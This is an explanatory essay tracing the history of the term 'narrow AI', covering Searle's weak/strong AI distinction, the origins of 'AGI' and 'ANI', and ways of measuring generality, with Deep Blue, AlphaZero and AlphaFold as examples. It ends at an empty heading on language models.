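# Narrow AI: the history of the term and its different meanings

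## Is "weak AI" the same thing as "narrow AI"?

Many writers use "weak AI" as another name for narrow AI, but the term originally named a claim about how computers can help in the study of the mind, which has nothing to do with how many tasks a machine can perform. Narrow AI is artificial intelligence that performs well only within one task or domain. The usual example is a chess engine, which can beat any human player but do nothing else. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, would lose to children with no chess expertise if asked to play a new variant of chess, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* entry. People typically have to reprogram or reconfigure a narrow system when its context changes even a little, according to *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023). The opposite of narrow AI is artificial general intelligence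 (AGI), which can handle roughly the range of intellectual tasks that people can, though researchers have no agreed test for it.

### Searle's two claims

The philosopher John Searle distinguished weak AI from strong AI in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). According to weak AI, which he also called "cautious" AI, the computer is a very powerful tool for studying the mind because it lets researchers formulate and test hypotheses more rigorously. For instance, a psychologist might write a program that embodies a theory of memory and check whether it makes the same mistakes as people do. According to strong AI, "the appropriately programmed computer really is a mind". On this view, the computer literally understands things, and its program explains how humans understand them.

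Weak AI and strong AI are claims about what programs show about minds, not two kinds of machine. Supporters of the two claims can look at the same program on the same computer and disagree about whether it is a useful model or a mind. Searle had "no objection to the claims of weak AI", at least for the purposes of the article, and argued only against strong AI. He accepted that machines can think, since he considered human beings thinking machines, and he thought an artificial machine with the same causal powers as a brain could think too. But he denied that running a program could ever be enough by itself.

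### The Chinese room

Searle's example was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. The story does not say whether he ate the hamburger, but any reader would presumably answer that he did not. Schank's program could give such answers because it contained a representation of what people generally know about restaurants. Supporters of strong AI said that the program literally understood the story.

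To test this, Searle imagines that he is locked in a room and knows no Chinese. People outside give him a batch of Chinese writing, then a second batch with English rules for matching its symbols to those in the first. A third batch comes with more English rules, including rules for which Chinese symbols to hand back. He identifies the symbols only by their shapes. Unknown to him, the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions. They call the symbols he returns answers, and the English rules the program.

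They also give him stories and questions in English, which he answers as any English speaker would. Eventually he follows the rules so well, and the programmers write them so well, that his Chinese answers are "absolutely indistinguishable" from a native speaker's. Yet he understands the English stories and none of the Chinese. Since he has done everything a computer does when it runs the program, Searle concludes that the computer does not understand the stories either.

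The best-known reply from defenders of strong AI, the systems reply, is that the man is only one part of a larger system, which also includes the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols. The whole system understands Chinese, even though the man does not. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and symbols and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still would not understand Chinese. Searle also rejects the suggestion that a separate subsystem inside the man understands it, because the only ground for saying so is that the right answers come out, and whether right answers are enough for understanding is the point in dispute.

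The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* entry describes the debate over Searle's argument as inconclusive. In *Peirce's revenge on the Chinese Room*, Loginov, Vasilyev and colleagues (2026) imagine a tiny demon that replaces the chemicals in a Chinese speaker's brain and carries the same signals between neurons. The speaker presumably still understands Chinese, although the demon need not, so it may be a mistake to look for understanding in one part of a system. Searle could reply, they add, that the speaker still perceives and acts in the world, while the man in the room only shuffles symbols.

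### Breadth and minds

The systems reply does not dispute that the room answers as well as a native speaker, and this matters most for the meaning of "weak AI". Searle even says that the man inside can pass the Turing test, in which a machine has to converse in writing so well that a judge cannot tell it from a person. An unrestricted conversation can turn to any subject, so a system that passes needs great breadth, meaning the ability to do many different tasks.

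Searle considers a robot whose behaviour is indistinguishable from a human being's "over a large range". He accepts that people would find it irresistible to credit the robot with a mind if they didn't know how it worked, but argues that they should stop doing so once they learned that a formal program produced its behaviour. Such a robot would be a good candidate for AGI by today's definition, yet Searle would still say that it understood nothing. Accepting only weak AI therefore gives no reason to expect programs to stay narrow.

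How many things a system can do is therefore a separate question from whether it has a mind. Verdicchio, in *Marking the lines of Artificial Intelligence*, describes the first as a matter of quantity and the second as a matter of quality, meaning what it is like to be the system. The two questions have four possible combinations of answers. The table includes a large language model (LLM), which learns mainly by predicting text and which people can then ask to do many different tasks.

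| | Narrow | Broad |
|---|---|---|
| No mind | A chess engine | An LLM, if Searle is right |
| Has a mind | Schank's story program, if its strong-AI supporters were right | A human being; also an LLM, if running the right program is enough and it runs one |

The chess engine is the easy case, though there is some dissent even here. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1979 that machines as simple as thermostats can be said to have beliefs, and that most machines capable of solving problems seem to have them. Taken literally, this would mean that a chess engine has beliefs about the board and belongs in the lower row. Searle quoted the remark to warn that a theory that attributes beliefs to thermostats cannot explain what distinguishes a mind from everything else.

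Both placements are open to dispute for an LLM. It is much broader than a chess engine, but it may not be broad enough to count as general. On the question of whether it has a mind, Searle meant his argument to cover any program, which puts the LLM in the upper row. Lieto (2024), in *Evitare la trappola comportamentista e la confusione tra sistemi human-like e human-level*, also warns against inferring too much from good answers. An AI system may produce the same output as a person without the competence that explains the person's output, just as a jet and a bird both fly but by different mechanisms.

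Loginov and colleagues also challenge the upper right cell, because they doubt that Searle's room could hold an unrestricted conversation. Ordinary conversation depends on more than rules for matching shapes, including timing and references to things around the speakers. If Searle lets all this into the room, the man may begin to understand some Chinese. If he keeps it out, the room may fail the test, and then it is not an example of perfect performance without understanding. They apply the same dilemma to arguments that LLMs merely manipulate text. This is a serious objection to the thought experiment, but removing one reason to deny that a program could understand does not prove that any existing LLM does.

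The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made an older argument that breadth requires a mind. As Verdicchio recounts it, people get their common sense from conscious experience and need it to cope with new situations. Verdicchio therefore calls the two contrasts "orthogonal but not completely independent". If Dreyfus was right, no mindless machine could become fully general, though Loginov and colleagues note that progress in AI has since weakened many of his claims about what machines cannot do. Even if weak AI and narrow AI always occurred together, the terms would still have different meanings, just as "heart" and "kidney" would if every animal with one also had the other.

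### How "weak" came to mean "narrow"

The meaning shifted through several versions, some of them in teaching materials. An influential version appears in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. In an edition from the early 2000s, the chapter *Philosophical Foundations* defines the weak AI hypothesis as the claim that machines could act intelligently, or at least act as if they were intelligent, and the strong AI hypothesis as the claim that machines that do so are actually thinking.

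Russell and Norvig's strong AI hypothesis is close to Searle's. Their weak AI hypothesis is about what machines can do, while Searle's weak AI is about what researchers can learn about the mind by using them. A program that psychologists learn nothing from could still confirm Russell and Norvig's version. Their version also sets no limit on breadth, so an AGI would be the best possible confirmation of it, whether or not the AGI had a mind.

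Russell and Norvig add that most AI researchers take the weak hypothesis for granted and do not care about the strong one, as long as their programs work. They compare asking whether machines think to asking whether submarines swim. English speakers say that aeroplanes fly but not that submarines swim, and this makes no difference to the people who build submarines. This lack of interest probably made it easier for the terms to change meaning. Engineers had little use for terms that distinguished real from simulated understanding, but found it useful to distinguish limited from unlimited systems.

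Other accounts turn Searle's claim into a project to build machines. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), a philosophy book, describes his weak AI as a project to create machines that appear to think. The Open University's *Weak artificial intelligence*, a course page, quotes Searle's definition and then calls weak AI an intensely practical engineering discipline that aims to build systems with "recognisable, if limited, intelligent behaviour", although the definition doesn't mention a limit. By 2019, slides for an AI course at Simon Fraser University used "strong AI" and "weak AI" to mean general and narrow AI. They defined strong AI as a system that can do everything a human can do, and weak AI as one that can do something as well as a human or better.

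Some later authors have read the new meaning back into the 1980 article. McBride (2017), in *Scientists in silico?*, writes that Searle divided AI into "strong" (general-purpose) and "weak", and describes a weak AI as a program with a "specific, reduced remit". Searle did not make this distinction. The sentence that McBride quotes from him is about whether computers understand, not how many things they can do. Schank's program, on which Searle tested the strong claim, answered questions about simple stories and was not general-purpose. McBride's own example mixes the two ideas. In it, a weak AI sorts pictures into cars, flowers and cats, while a strong AI does the same and also wonders how much the car costs. Wondering is both an extra ability and a conscious thought, so it is unclear which of these makes the AI strong.

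The newer usage is now common in philosophy too. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) defines weak AI as narrower than human intelligence, giving chess computers and route planners as examples, and defines strong AI by its flexibility or generality. The inventor and author Ray Kurzweil uses "strong AI" in a similar way. On this definition, chatbots that can talk about many subjects are evidence that strong AI is "increasingly becoming a reality". They are not evidence of strong AI in Searle's sense, because his argument already assumes that a computer can give fluent answers.

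Merging the terms can also make having a mind part of the definition of AGI. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) gives "weak AI" as another name for domain-specific systems and "strong AI" as another name for AGI, then lists consciousness and emotions among the things an AGI is supposed to have. A reader who accepts that list could conclude that a machine without feelings cannot be general, however many tasks it masters. That conclusion doesn't follow if AGI is defined by its range of abilities.

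Searle's sense is still used alongside the new one. *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* (2025) uses "weak AI" for simulating minds to help study them, and "strong AI" for trying to realise mental states in a computer. Aalto University's *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, part of a course on generative models, says students should be able to explain how the distinction between narrow and general AI differs from the philosophical debate about weak and strong AI.

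Lieto's work on computer models of the mind gives another reason to distinguish weak AI from narrow AI. If weak AI means using computers as tools for studying the mind, many successful narrow systems contribute little to it. Lieto (2022), in *Analyzing the Explanatory Power of Bionic Systems With the Minimal Cognitive Grid*, gives the examples of Watson, IBM's question-answering system, and AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program. Both outperformed people, but neither explains how people solve the same problems, because their designers aimed to match human results, not human mechanisms. Lieto's method for assessing such models rates their generality separately from how closely their workings resemble those of the natural system. A program that does a single task may or may not, therefore, be a good model of how people do it.

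## Where did "narrow AI" and "ANI" come from, and why did the contrast with AGI catch on?

"Narrow AI" and "artificial general intelligence" came into use in the early 2000s among a few writers who thought that AI research had drifted away from its original goal of building machines with general intelligence. The field's founders had needed neither term because they called that goal "artificial intelligence".

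### From general ambition to single domains

In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) proposed a two-month study by ten men, based on the conjecture that a machine could in principle simulate every feature of intelligence. They hoped to find out how to make machines use language, form abstractions, solve problems that only humans could then solve, and improve themselves. They thought the main obstacle was people's inability to write good enough programs, rather than the computers' speed or memory.

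In the late 1950s, Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and J. C. Shaw began work on the General Problem Solver (GPS), a famous early attempt at generality. GPS split a goal, such as solving a puzzle, into smaller and smaller subgoals until a simple rule of thumb could handle each one. Although this method was general, GPS could solve only a small range of problems, such as the Towers of Hanoi and puzzles like DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, in which each letter stands for a digit. These are not really general problems, according to Pennachin and Goertzel in *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, and GPS learned nothing from solving them.

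Other researchers got better results by giving programs detailed knowledge of one subject. In *DENDRAL*, Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues (1993) describe their program of the same name as the first expert system for scientific hypothesis formation. An expert system applies a specialist's knowledge, often written as rules, to problems in one field. DENDRAL worked out the structure of molecules from the output of a mass spectrometer, an instrument that breaks molecules into fragments with an electron beam and records the fragments' weights.

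DENDRAL began with general methods. One part of the program listed the chemically plausible structures, and another predicted the spectrum each would produce, which the program compared with the real data. Larger molecules had so many candidates that testing each one took too much computer time, so the team added rules for particular families of molecules. One amine with 20 carbon atoms had 14,715,813 possible structures. The rules cut these to 1,284,792 using the mass spectrum alone, and to one using data from a second instrument as well. The team estimated that the specialised methods could be up to 30,000 times as fast as the most general ones.

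In *On Generality and Problem Solving*, Feigenbaum, Buchanan and Lederberg distinguished a program's "generality", the range of problems it will attempt, from its "expertness", how good its answers are and how efficiently it reaches them. This is close to today's distinction between breadth and performance. They thought that a gain in one usually meant some loss in the other. In the Stanford catalogue entry for *On Generality of Problem Solving* (1971), a note with Feigenbaum's initials calls the paper the first publication of DENDRAL's lesson that "knowledge is power". The paper also reports a view that general problem-solvers are "too weak" to be the basis of high-performance systems. So in 1971 "weak" could be a complaint about general programs, though many people now use it for specialised ones.

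DENDRAL's designers kept the general methods for molecules that no specialist rules covered, and they wrote another program that used the general theory of mass spectrometry to produce new sets of specialist rules. Much of the field specialised further. According to Wang (2007), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, mainstream AI moved towards domain-specific problems in the 1970s and 1980s, partly because building a general system had proved so difficult.

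Marvin Minsky, who had co-written the Dartmouth proposal, later complained that researchers had only "collections of dumb specialists in small domains". Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) quote him in *Artificial general intelligence* and date the interview to 2000, but it comes from *HAL's Legacy*, a book about the computer in the film *2001*. The book came out in December 1996 (Los Angeles Times, 1997). According to its introduction, *HAL Origins*, Minsky argued that early success made researchers overconfident, and that they moved on to practical problems such as chess and speech recognition before they understood the general principles of learning, reasoning and creativity.

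Minsky could describe the problem without a special term, but the vocabulary was getting awkward because "AI" now covered both the specialized systems he complained about and the general intelligence he found lacking. *HAL Origins* had to call general intelligence "true AI".

### Who chose the words?

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, had the same difficulty. In *The Webmind AI Engine* (2001), he contrasted "Real AI" with the "highly specialized problems" that almost everyone else was working on. Around 2002, he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI, provisionally titled "Real AI". Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that he thought this title too controversial, presumably because it implied that other people's AI was fake, and emailed friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, who had worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, suggested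 "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel "didn't love it tremendously" but found nothing better.

A few years later, someone told Goertzel that the physicist Mark Gubrud had already used the phrase in 1997, when writing about nanotechnology and national security. The timeline *Evolving definitions of powerful AI* quotes Gubrud's description of systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can "acquire, manipulate and reason with general knowledge", and are usable in essentially any operation that would otherwise need a human intelligence. This is the earliest use of the term found so far, but AI researchers seem not to have noticed it. According to Goertzel, the term spread because of Legg's suggestion.

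The origin of "narrow AI" is less clear. The earliest use found so far is by Ray Kurzweil, in September 2002, but the phrase is ordinary enough that others may well have used it earlier. *Advanced Human Intelligence* (Treder, 2005) quotes an August 2005 essay in *Forbes* in which Kurzweil defines narrow AI as machine intelligence that "equals or exceeds human intelligence for specific tasks". Goertzel (2007) said he believed he had picked up the term from one of Kurzweil's books, which is good evidence of where he got it but weaker evidence that Kurzweil invented it.

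Kurzweil used the term to show how much AI had already achieved. He cited programs that routed emails, diagnosed heart disease and landed aeroplanes, and wrote that modern civilisation would grind to a halt if all such software stopped working. Pennachin and Goertzel used the term to point out what most AI research was leaving out. Their definition is also less demanding, since it only requires a program to show intelligence in a specialised area. A mediocre chess program would meet their definition but not Kurzweil's.

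Kurzweil's word for the opposite of narrow AI was "strong AI", by which he meant machine intelligence with the full range of human intelligence. Goertzel gives two reasons for avoiding it:

- The opposite of "strong" is "weak", which seemed needlessly insulting to people who built existing systems. Deep Blue, he points out, is "a rather strong chess player". Kurzweil avoided this problem by pairing "strong" with "narrow", but Goertzel thought the two words made a poor pair.
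- "Strong AI" already had a meaning in philosophy, the one that Searle gave it.

"General" is a better opposite of "narrow" than "strong" is, because "general" and "narrow" both describe breadth, while a strong chess program can be as narrow as a weak one. Goertzel still had reservations about the word, since every real system is better at some problems than others. Pennachin and Goertzel note that even human intelligence is "not all that general". For example, most people are poor at estimating probabilities in the abstract but do much better when the same problem involves a familiar social situation.

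The new name also helped scattered researchers organise. About 40 attended a workshop on AGI in 2006, according to Wang, and they started their own conferences in 2008 and a journal in 2009. Many saw AGI as the original AI, with a "G" added because "AI" had come to mean specialised work.

### Would narrow systems grow into general ones?

Kurzweil and Goertzel agreed on what narrow AI was but disagreed about where it was heading. Kurzweil expected narrow systems to take on a gradually wider range of tasks until they amounted to strong AI. Goertzel thought one big lesson of the previous four or five decades was how little progress in narrow AI contributed to general AI. He said people in the 1960s had expected programs like Deep Blue to be big steps towards machines that could really think. Such programs had turned out to be useful, but he thought it was "not quite accurate" to call them stepping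 stones.

In their opening chapter, he and Pennachin put this more mildly. They accept that solving narrow problems helps to some extent, but argue that the best way to build one ability in isolation is often very different from the best way to build it into a complete mind. Computer chess is an example. According to *HAL Origins*, researchers first tried to copy how grandmasters recognise important arrangements of pieces. This proved difficult, and searching through huge numbers of possible moves worked better. The search made the programs much better at chess, but it probably taught researchers less about how people think than the original approach might have.

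LLMs support part of each view. Predicting text looks like a narrow task, yet these models can write software, translate and answer questions about chemistry. Their range has grown over successive versions, and they came out of mainstream AI. This fits Kurzweil's expectation quite well. But LLMs do not show that the systems on his 2005 list were turning into strong AI, because developers did not build chatbots by adding tasks to systems like autopilots.

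For the same reason, LLMs do not refute what Goertzel said about Deep Blue, since they do not contain its chess search. They are more of a problem for his ideas about what would work instead. Pennachin and Goertzel believed that their own Novamente system, which combined several approaches to AI, had an "excellent chance" of reaching AGI. The broadest systems so far have instead come from deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data. Pennachin and Goertzel did allow for this in the chapter, writing that AGI might arrive through methods "totally unrelated" to those in the book.

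Goertzel was largely right about chess programs if a narrow system counts as a stepping stone only when it becomes part of the general one. He was probably too pessimistic if it also counts when it produces methods that later systems use, because researchers working on narrow tasks such as recognising images helped develop deep learning. He granted that narrow programs had provided "useful tools and insights", so the disagreement is partly about how much those were worth.

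LLMs also do not settle whether the rest of the way to AGI requires a different design. Wang complains that many people now treat "AGI" and "LLM" as synonyms and do not know about other approaches. Because researchers have no agreed measure of AGI, he regards announcements that it has arrived as personal opinions. If LLMs turn out to lack something that only an integrated design can supply, Goertzel could still be right that a different design is needed.

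### Why safety writers adopted the contrast

People who worried about the risks of advanced AI had their own reason to care about breadth. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky call AGI the "emerging term of art" for "real" AI and cite Goertzel and Pennachin's book. They compare existing AI programs to bees, which build hives, and beavers, which build dams. Neither animal can learn to build what the other builds, but a human can learn to build both by watching them.

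Their safety argument starts with ordinary engineering. The designers of a nuclear reactor consider what could go wrong inside it, such as a valve failing, and make sure that no such failure leads to a catastrophe. The designer of a toaster plans for bread but not for cloth, so cloth put in the toaster may catch fire.

Deep Blue already made this kind of planning impossible. Its programmers could not enter a move for every chess position, because there are far too many. If they had entered the moves they thought best, it would have played no better than they did. To build a program that could beat the world champion, they had to give up predicting its individual moves. They could still predict that its moves would tend to lead to a win, which the rules of chess define exactly.

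An AGI would work in many domains, including situations that neither its designers nor its users had foreseen, and it would have no equivalent of checkmate to aim for. Bostrom and Yudkowsky argue that its designers would have to specify good behaviour by its consequences, such as not harming humans, and the system would have to work out what those consequences were. Because designers could no longer check its behaviour in every context, they would have to verify what it was trying to do. Bostrom and Yudkowsky admit that this sounds uncomfortable, and compare it to an engineer who promises that an aeroplane is very safe but has no idea whether it will flap its wings or fill itself with helium. Still, they find it hard to see what other guarantee anyone could give for a general intelligence.

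The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, later used the same comparison. MIRI (2014) wrote that an AGI would cope with arbitrary environments the way Deep Blue copes with arbitrary chess positions, and that this breadth would make it both very valuable to science and a unique safety challenge.

The argument works best when the narrow system is a chess program, but many narrow systems work in messier conditions. Bostrom and Yudkowsky's article opens with an imagined bank that uses an algorithm to recommend which mortgage applications to approve. The algorithm has no information about race, yet it rejects black applicants and accepts equally qualified white ones, perhaps because it uses their addresses. It has a single task but still does something that the bank did not intend and may struggle to explain. A self-driving car also has a single task, and it meets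 situations that its designers never imagined.

This argument therefore depends on how well people can anticipate the situations a system will face and define success in them. People may or may not be able to do this for a narrow system, while an AGI would by definition have to cope with a wide range of unfamiliar problems. The argument gives a good reason to treat AGI as a special problem, but it doesn't justify assuming that narrow systems are safe.

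The contrast spread beyond the small AGI community partly because anyone who accepted it had a reason to ask how broad a system was, whatever they thought about machine minds. Companies later adopted the term "AGI" for their own goals. OpenAI's 2018 charter, which *Evolving definitions of powerful AI* quotes, made AGI the subject of the company's mission and defined it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". That definition is about jobs and does not include the word "narrow".

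### ANI, AGI and ASI

"Artificial narrow intelligence" (ANI) is another name for narrow AI, with an abbreviation to match AGI. The writer Tim Urban popularised it in 2015 in "The AI Revolution", an essay on the blog Wait But Why, though he may not have invented it. He presented ANI as the first of three steps, followed by AGI and then artificial superintelligence (ASI), which far exceeds human abilities in nearly every field. By April 2018, according to the blog post *AI* (2018), the distinction between ANI and AGI was common in popular technology writing, where people often used the terms imprecisely.

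The sequence of ANI, AGI and ASI is easy to remember and fits on a slide. Rich Heimann, who had seen too many corporate and government presentations begin with it, criticised it in 2022 in TechTalks' *The truth about the AI alphabet soup (ANI, AGI, ASI)*. He argues that the three categories suggest a "false continuum", as if someone could start by working on ANI and finish with ASI. The categories do not correspond to particular technologies, and he thinks calling something "narrow" adds almost no information because everything is narrow. He also objects to judging real systems against imaginary ones such as AGI, and writes that nobody compares birds to griffins.

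In the comments below the article, one reader said he could not recall an AI research paper that used all three terms, but that the distinction between specialised and general systems does come up in research. Another said that AGI should simply mean AI that is "not limited to a well constrained domain". Together, these comments make a good reply to Heimann. The three labels may be crude, but some systems plainly can do a wider range of things than others, and people need words for that. The comparison with griffins is also weaker than it looks. Pennachin and Goertzel had already argued that AGI is unlike a perpetual motion machine, because known physics gives strong reasons to think such a machine is impossible but no such reasons to think AGI is. LLMs have since weakened the comparison further, because they can do far more kinds of task than the systems Kurzweil and Goertzel called narrow.

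Heimann's objection to the order of the steps is more convincing. It resembles Goertzel's point about stepping stones, although Heimann has a low opinion of Goertzel's work. A better chess engine is not on its way to becoming an AGI just because ANI comes before AGI in the list. The steps also measure different things, since going from ANI to AGI is an increase in breadth, while going from AGI to ASI is mainly an increase in performance. Deep Blue therefore belongs on the lowest step, even though it was already better than any human at chess.

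## What makes a system narrow, and where do AlphaGo, AlphaFold and language models fall?

Deep Blue played chess better than any human and could do nothing else. ChatGPT, when OpenAI released it in 2022, could attempt almost any written task but did many of them badly. Comparing them requires measuring breadth and performance separately.

### Breadth and performance

*Position: Levels of AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), puts these two measurements on a grid. Shane Legg, who had suggested the term AGI to Goertzel, is a co-author. The paper measures performance against people who have the relevant skill, so it would compare a writing program only with literate, fluent adults. Breadth, which it calls generality, is the range of tasks on which a system reaches a chosen level of performance. "Narrow" means a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, and "general"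 means a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The table gives some of the paper's examples.

| Performance | Narrow | General |
|---|---|---|
| Emerging: equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| Competent: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson; the best LLMs on some tasks, such as short essays | None yet |
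| Expert: at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| Exceptional: at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| Superhuman: better than all humans | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, the chess engine Stockfish | None yet; this would be ASI |

Deep Blue and AlphaGo are one level below AlphaZero, presumably because each lost at least one game to a human champion. The chatbot ratings date from September 2023 and are well out of date, but the reasoning behind them still matters. A general system's level depends on how well it does most tasks. Those chatbots were competent at short essays and simple code but unreliable at mathematics and facts, so they counted only as "Emerging AGI". The best LLMs also appear in the narrow column, for the few tasks they did competently.

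The grid has only two columns for breadth, so a program that plays only chess and one that plays every board game would both be narrow. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised the grid for treating generality as all or nothing, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026). Their paper, *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), uses five levels of generality instead.

### Which tasks count?

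Suppose two systems attempt the same ten tasks, one of which is chess. System A scores 100 on chess and 0 on everything else. System B scores 60 on all ten. Their averages are 10 and 60, and A is the narrow one.

Now suppose the testers split chess into 16 tasks, such as openings, endgames and puzzles, and keep the other nine tasks. A scores 100 on 16 of the 25 tasks and averages 64, while B still averages 60. A now has the higher average, although neither system has changed.

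Breadth and performance are different things, but counting the tasks a system can do also requires deciding how well it has to do them. With the original list and a pass mark of 50, B can do ten tasks and A can do one. If the pass mark is raised to 70, A can still do one but B can do none.

Morris and colleagues do not specify which tasks should count or what share of them a general system must pass. They propose a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) instead draws on a psychological theory that divides human intelligence into broad abilities and many narrower ones. This gives testers a reason to choose one list of abilities over another, but that list describes human breadth, and a machine could be broad in other ways.

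Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, tried to avoid choosing a list by including every task that a computer could set. Their measure is:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

- π (pi) is the agent, meaning the system that is taking the test.
- μ (mu) is an environment, such as a game of chess. It receives the agent's actions and sends back observations and rewards.
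- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate, as long as the total reward in each never exceeds 1.
- V is the total reward that agent π can expect to earn in environment μ. This is the agent's performance.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2 to the power of −K(μ) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit halves it, so a 10-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit one has a weight of about one millionth.
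- Σ means that the formula adds up the weighted rewards from every environment. The total, Υ (upsilon), is the agent's "universal intelligence".

Legg and Hutter gave simpler environments more weight in their measure because they wanted it to reward agents for following Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, most people asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

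Deep Blue scores very low on this measure. It earns a high reward at chess, but chess takes many bits to describe, so it has a tiny weight, and Deep Blue earns little anywhere else. It even scores lower than a basic learning program that records which actions have earned rewards and usually repeats the best one. Deep Blue would easily beat that program at chess, but the program can pick up simple patterns in almost any environment.

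The formula states precisely what breadth could mean, but no one can use it to score real systems exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. It also turns the choice of tasks into a choice of weights, which people can dispute too. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) does not accept Occam's razor as a justification for the weights. Legg and Hutter say that even humans might not score much higher than some machine learning algorithms, because much of the human brain is specialised for processing information from the human senses.

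### Skill and learning

A test score is also little help in determining how a system got its skill. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that developers can give a system as much skill as they like through built-in knowledge or unlimited training data. For example, they could store a vast table of video game situations, with a good action for each, and have a program look up the closest match. With enough entries, the program could master the game without being able to do anything else.

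OpenAI Five beat top human players at the video game Dota 2 after training on 45,000 years of play. The program could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Within days of its public release, non-champion players had found reliable ways to beat it.

Chollet's argument also explains why chess once seemed a good test of intelligence. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have used a general ability to learn it, and could presumably have learned many other things instead. This inference fails for Deep Blue because its engineers did the learning and built the results into the machine.

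Chollet therefore defines intelligence as efficiency at acquiring new skills. This efficiency depends on how much skill a system gains across a range of tasks, given its built-in knowledge, its experience and how much the new tasks differ from those it has already encountered. On this definition, even system B's steady 60s are weak evidence of intelligence, because its developers may have prepared it for each of the ten tasks. It might score 0 on an eleventh. Adding more tasks to the test would not solve this problem if the developers knew about them in advance.

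*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply to Chollet written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all people mean by the word. People who ask whether a system is narrow may also want to know what it can do rather than how efficiently it learns. A company that needs software to translate letters and answer customers cares whether the software can do both, not how much text its developers used to train it. How well the software learns matters more if the company cannot list in advance the tasks it will need done.

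### Narrow systems and broader methods

Deep Blue took in a chess position and put out a move. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) explains that the system searched through possible continuations and scored the resulting positions on more than 8,000 features, such as the safety of the king. In its longer searches against Kasparov it examined an average of 126 million positions per second, and it won the 1997 match by 3.5 to 2.5. The system was narrow partly because of its hardware. It used 480 special chips, each containing what the paper calls "effectively a silicon chessboard", so IBM's engineers could not have taught it another game just by changing the software.

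Deep Blue's engineers had written down what makes a chess position strong. Researchers could not do this for Go, so AlphaGo had to learn it. The program took in the board as a 19 × 19 image and put out a move. One neural network suggested promising moves, another estimated who was winning, and a search program used both to look ahead. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, trained the networks on games by human experts and then on games the program played against itself. They report that AlphaGo won 99.8% of its games against other Go programs and beat the European champion 5–0. Later in 2016, it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1.

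AlphaZero, its successor, needed no human games. Its network took a board position and produced a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result, which guided its search. Given only the rules, it began by playing randomly against itself and adjusted the network to predict the moves its search selected and the results of the games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports a 100-game chess match against Stockfish. AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none, although it searched 80,000 positions per second to Stockfish's 70 million. It also beat leading programs at Go and at shogi, a Japanese relative of chess.

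The DeepMind team used the same algorithm, network design and nearly all the same settings for the three games, but they trained a separate copy of AlphaZero for each. The copy that beat Stockfish could not play Go. Each trained system was therefore narrow, although the method was much broader. The team broadened the method partly by removing features that worked only for Go. A Go position is equivalent to its rotations and mirror images, so the previous version, AlphaGo Zero, had trained on eight versions of each position. AlphaZero did not do this because it would not work for chess, where pawns move in only one direction.

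*Learning to Play* (2026), a book about games and machine learning, calls AlphaZero the first program to show that it is possible to be both general and strong. Feigenbaum and his colleagues had expected in 1971 that a gain in one would usually reduce the other. AlphaZero is a good counterexample if "general" describes the method rather than a trained system. Even the method needs exact rules and a clear result. Chollet wrote in 2019 that he knew of no use for AlphaGo or AlphaZero outside board games. DeepMind has since found some, including a search for faster ways to multiply matrices, which its researchers set up as a single-player game.

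AlphaFold 2 does a single task that matters to many people. It predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. It compares the sequence with related ones from other organisms. If two positions tend to change together, they probably touch when the protein folds, and a neural network uses such clues to calculate the atoms' coordinates. In a blind test in 2020, its median error for the protein's backbone was less than one ångström, about the width of an atom, while the next best method's was 2.8 ångströms. Morris and colleagues call it superhuman because it predicts structures better than the world's top scientists.

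A protein's shape affects what it does, so biologists use AlphaFold's predictions to study diseases, look for drugs and design enzymes. AlphaFold is still not broad in the sense that an LLM is, because it cannot plan the experiments or explain the disease. But one kind of output can have many uses, as a pocket calculator's does, so how narrow a system is doesn't determine how useful it is.

### Are language models narrow or general?

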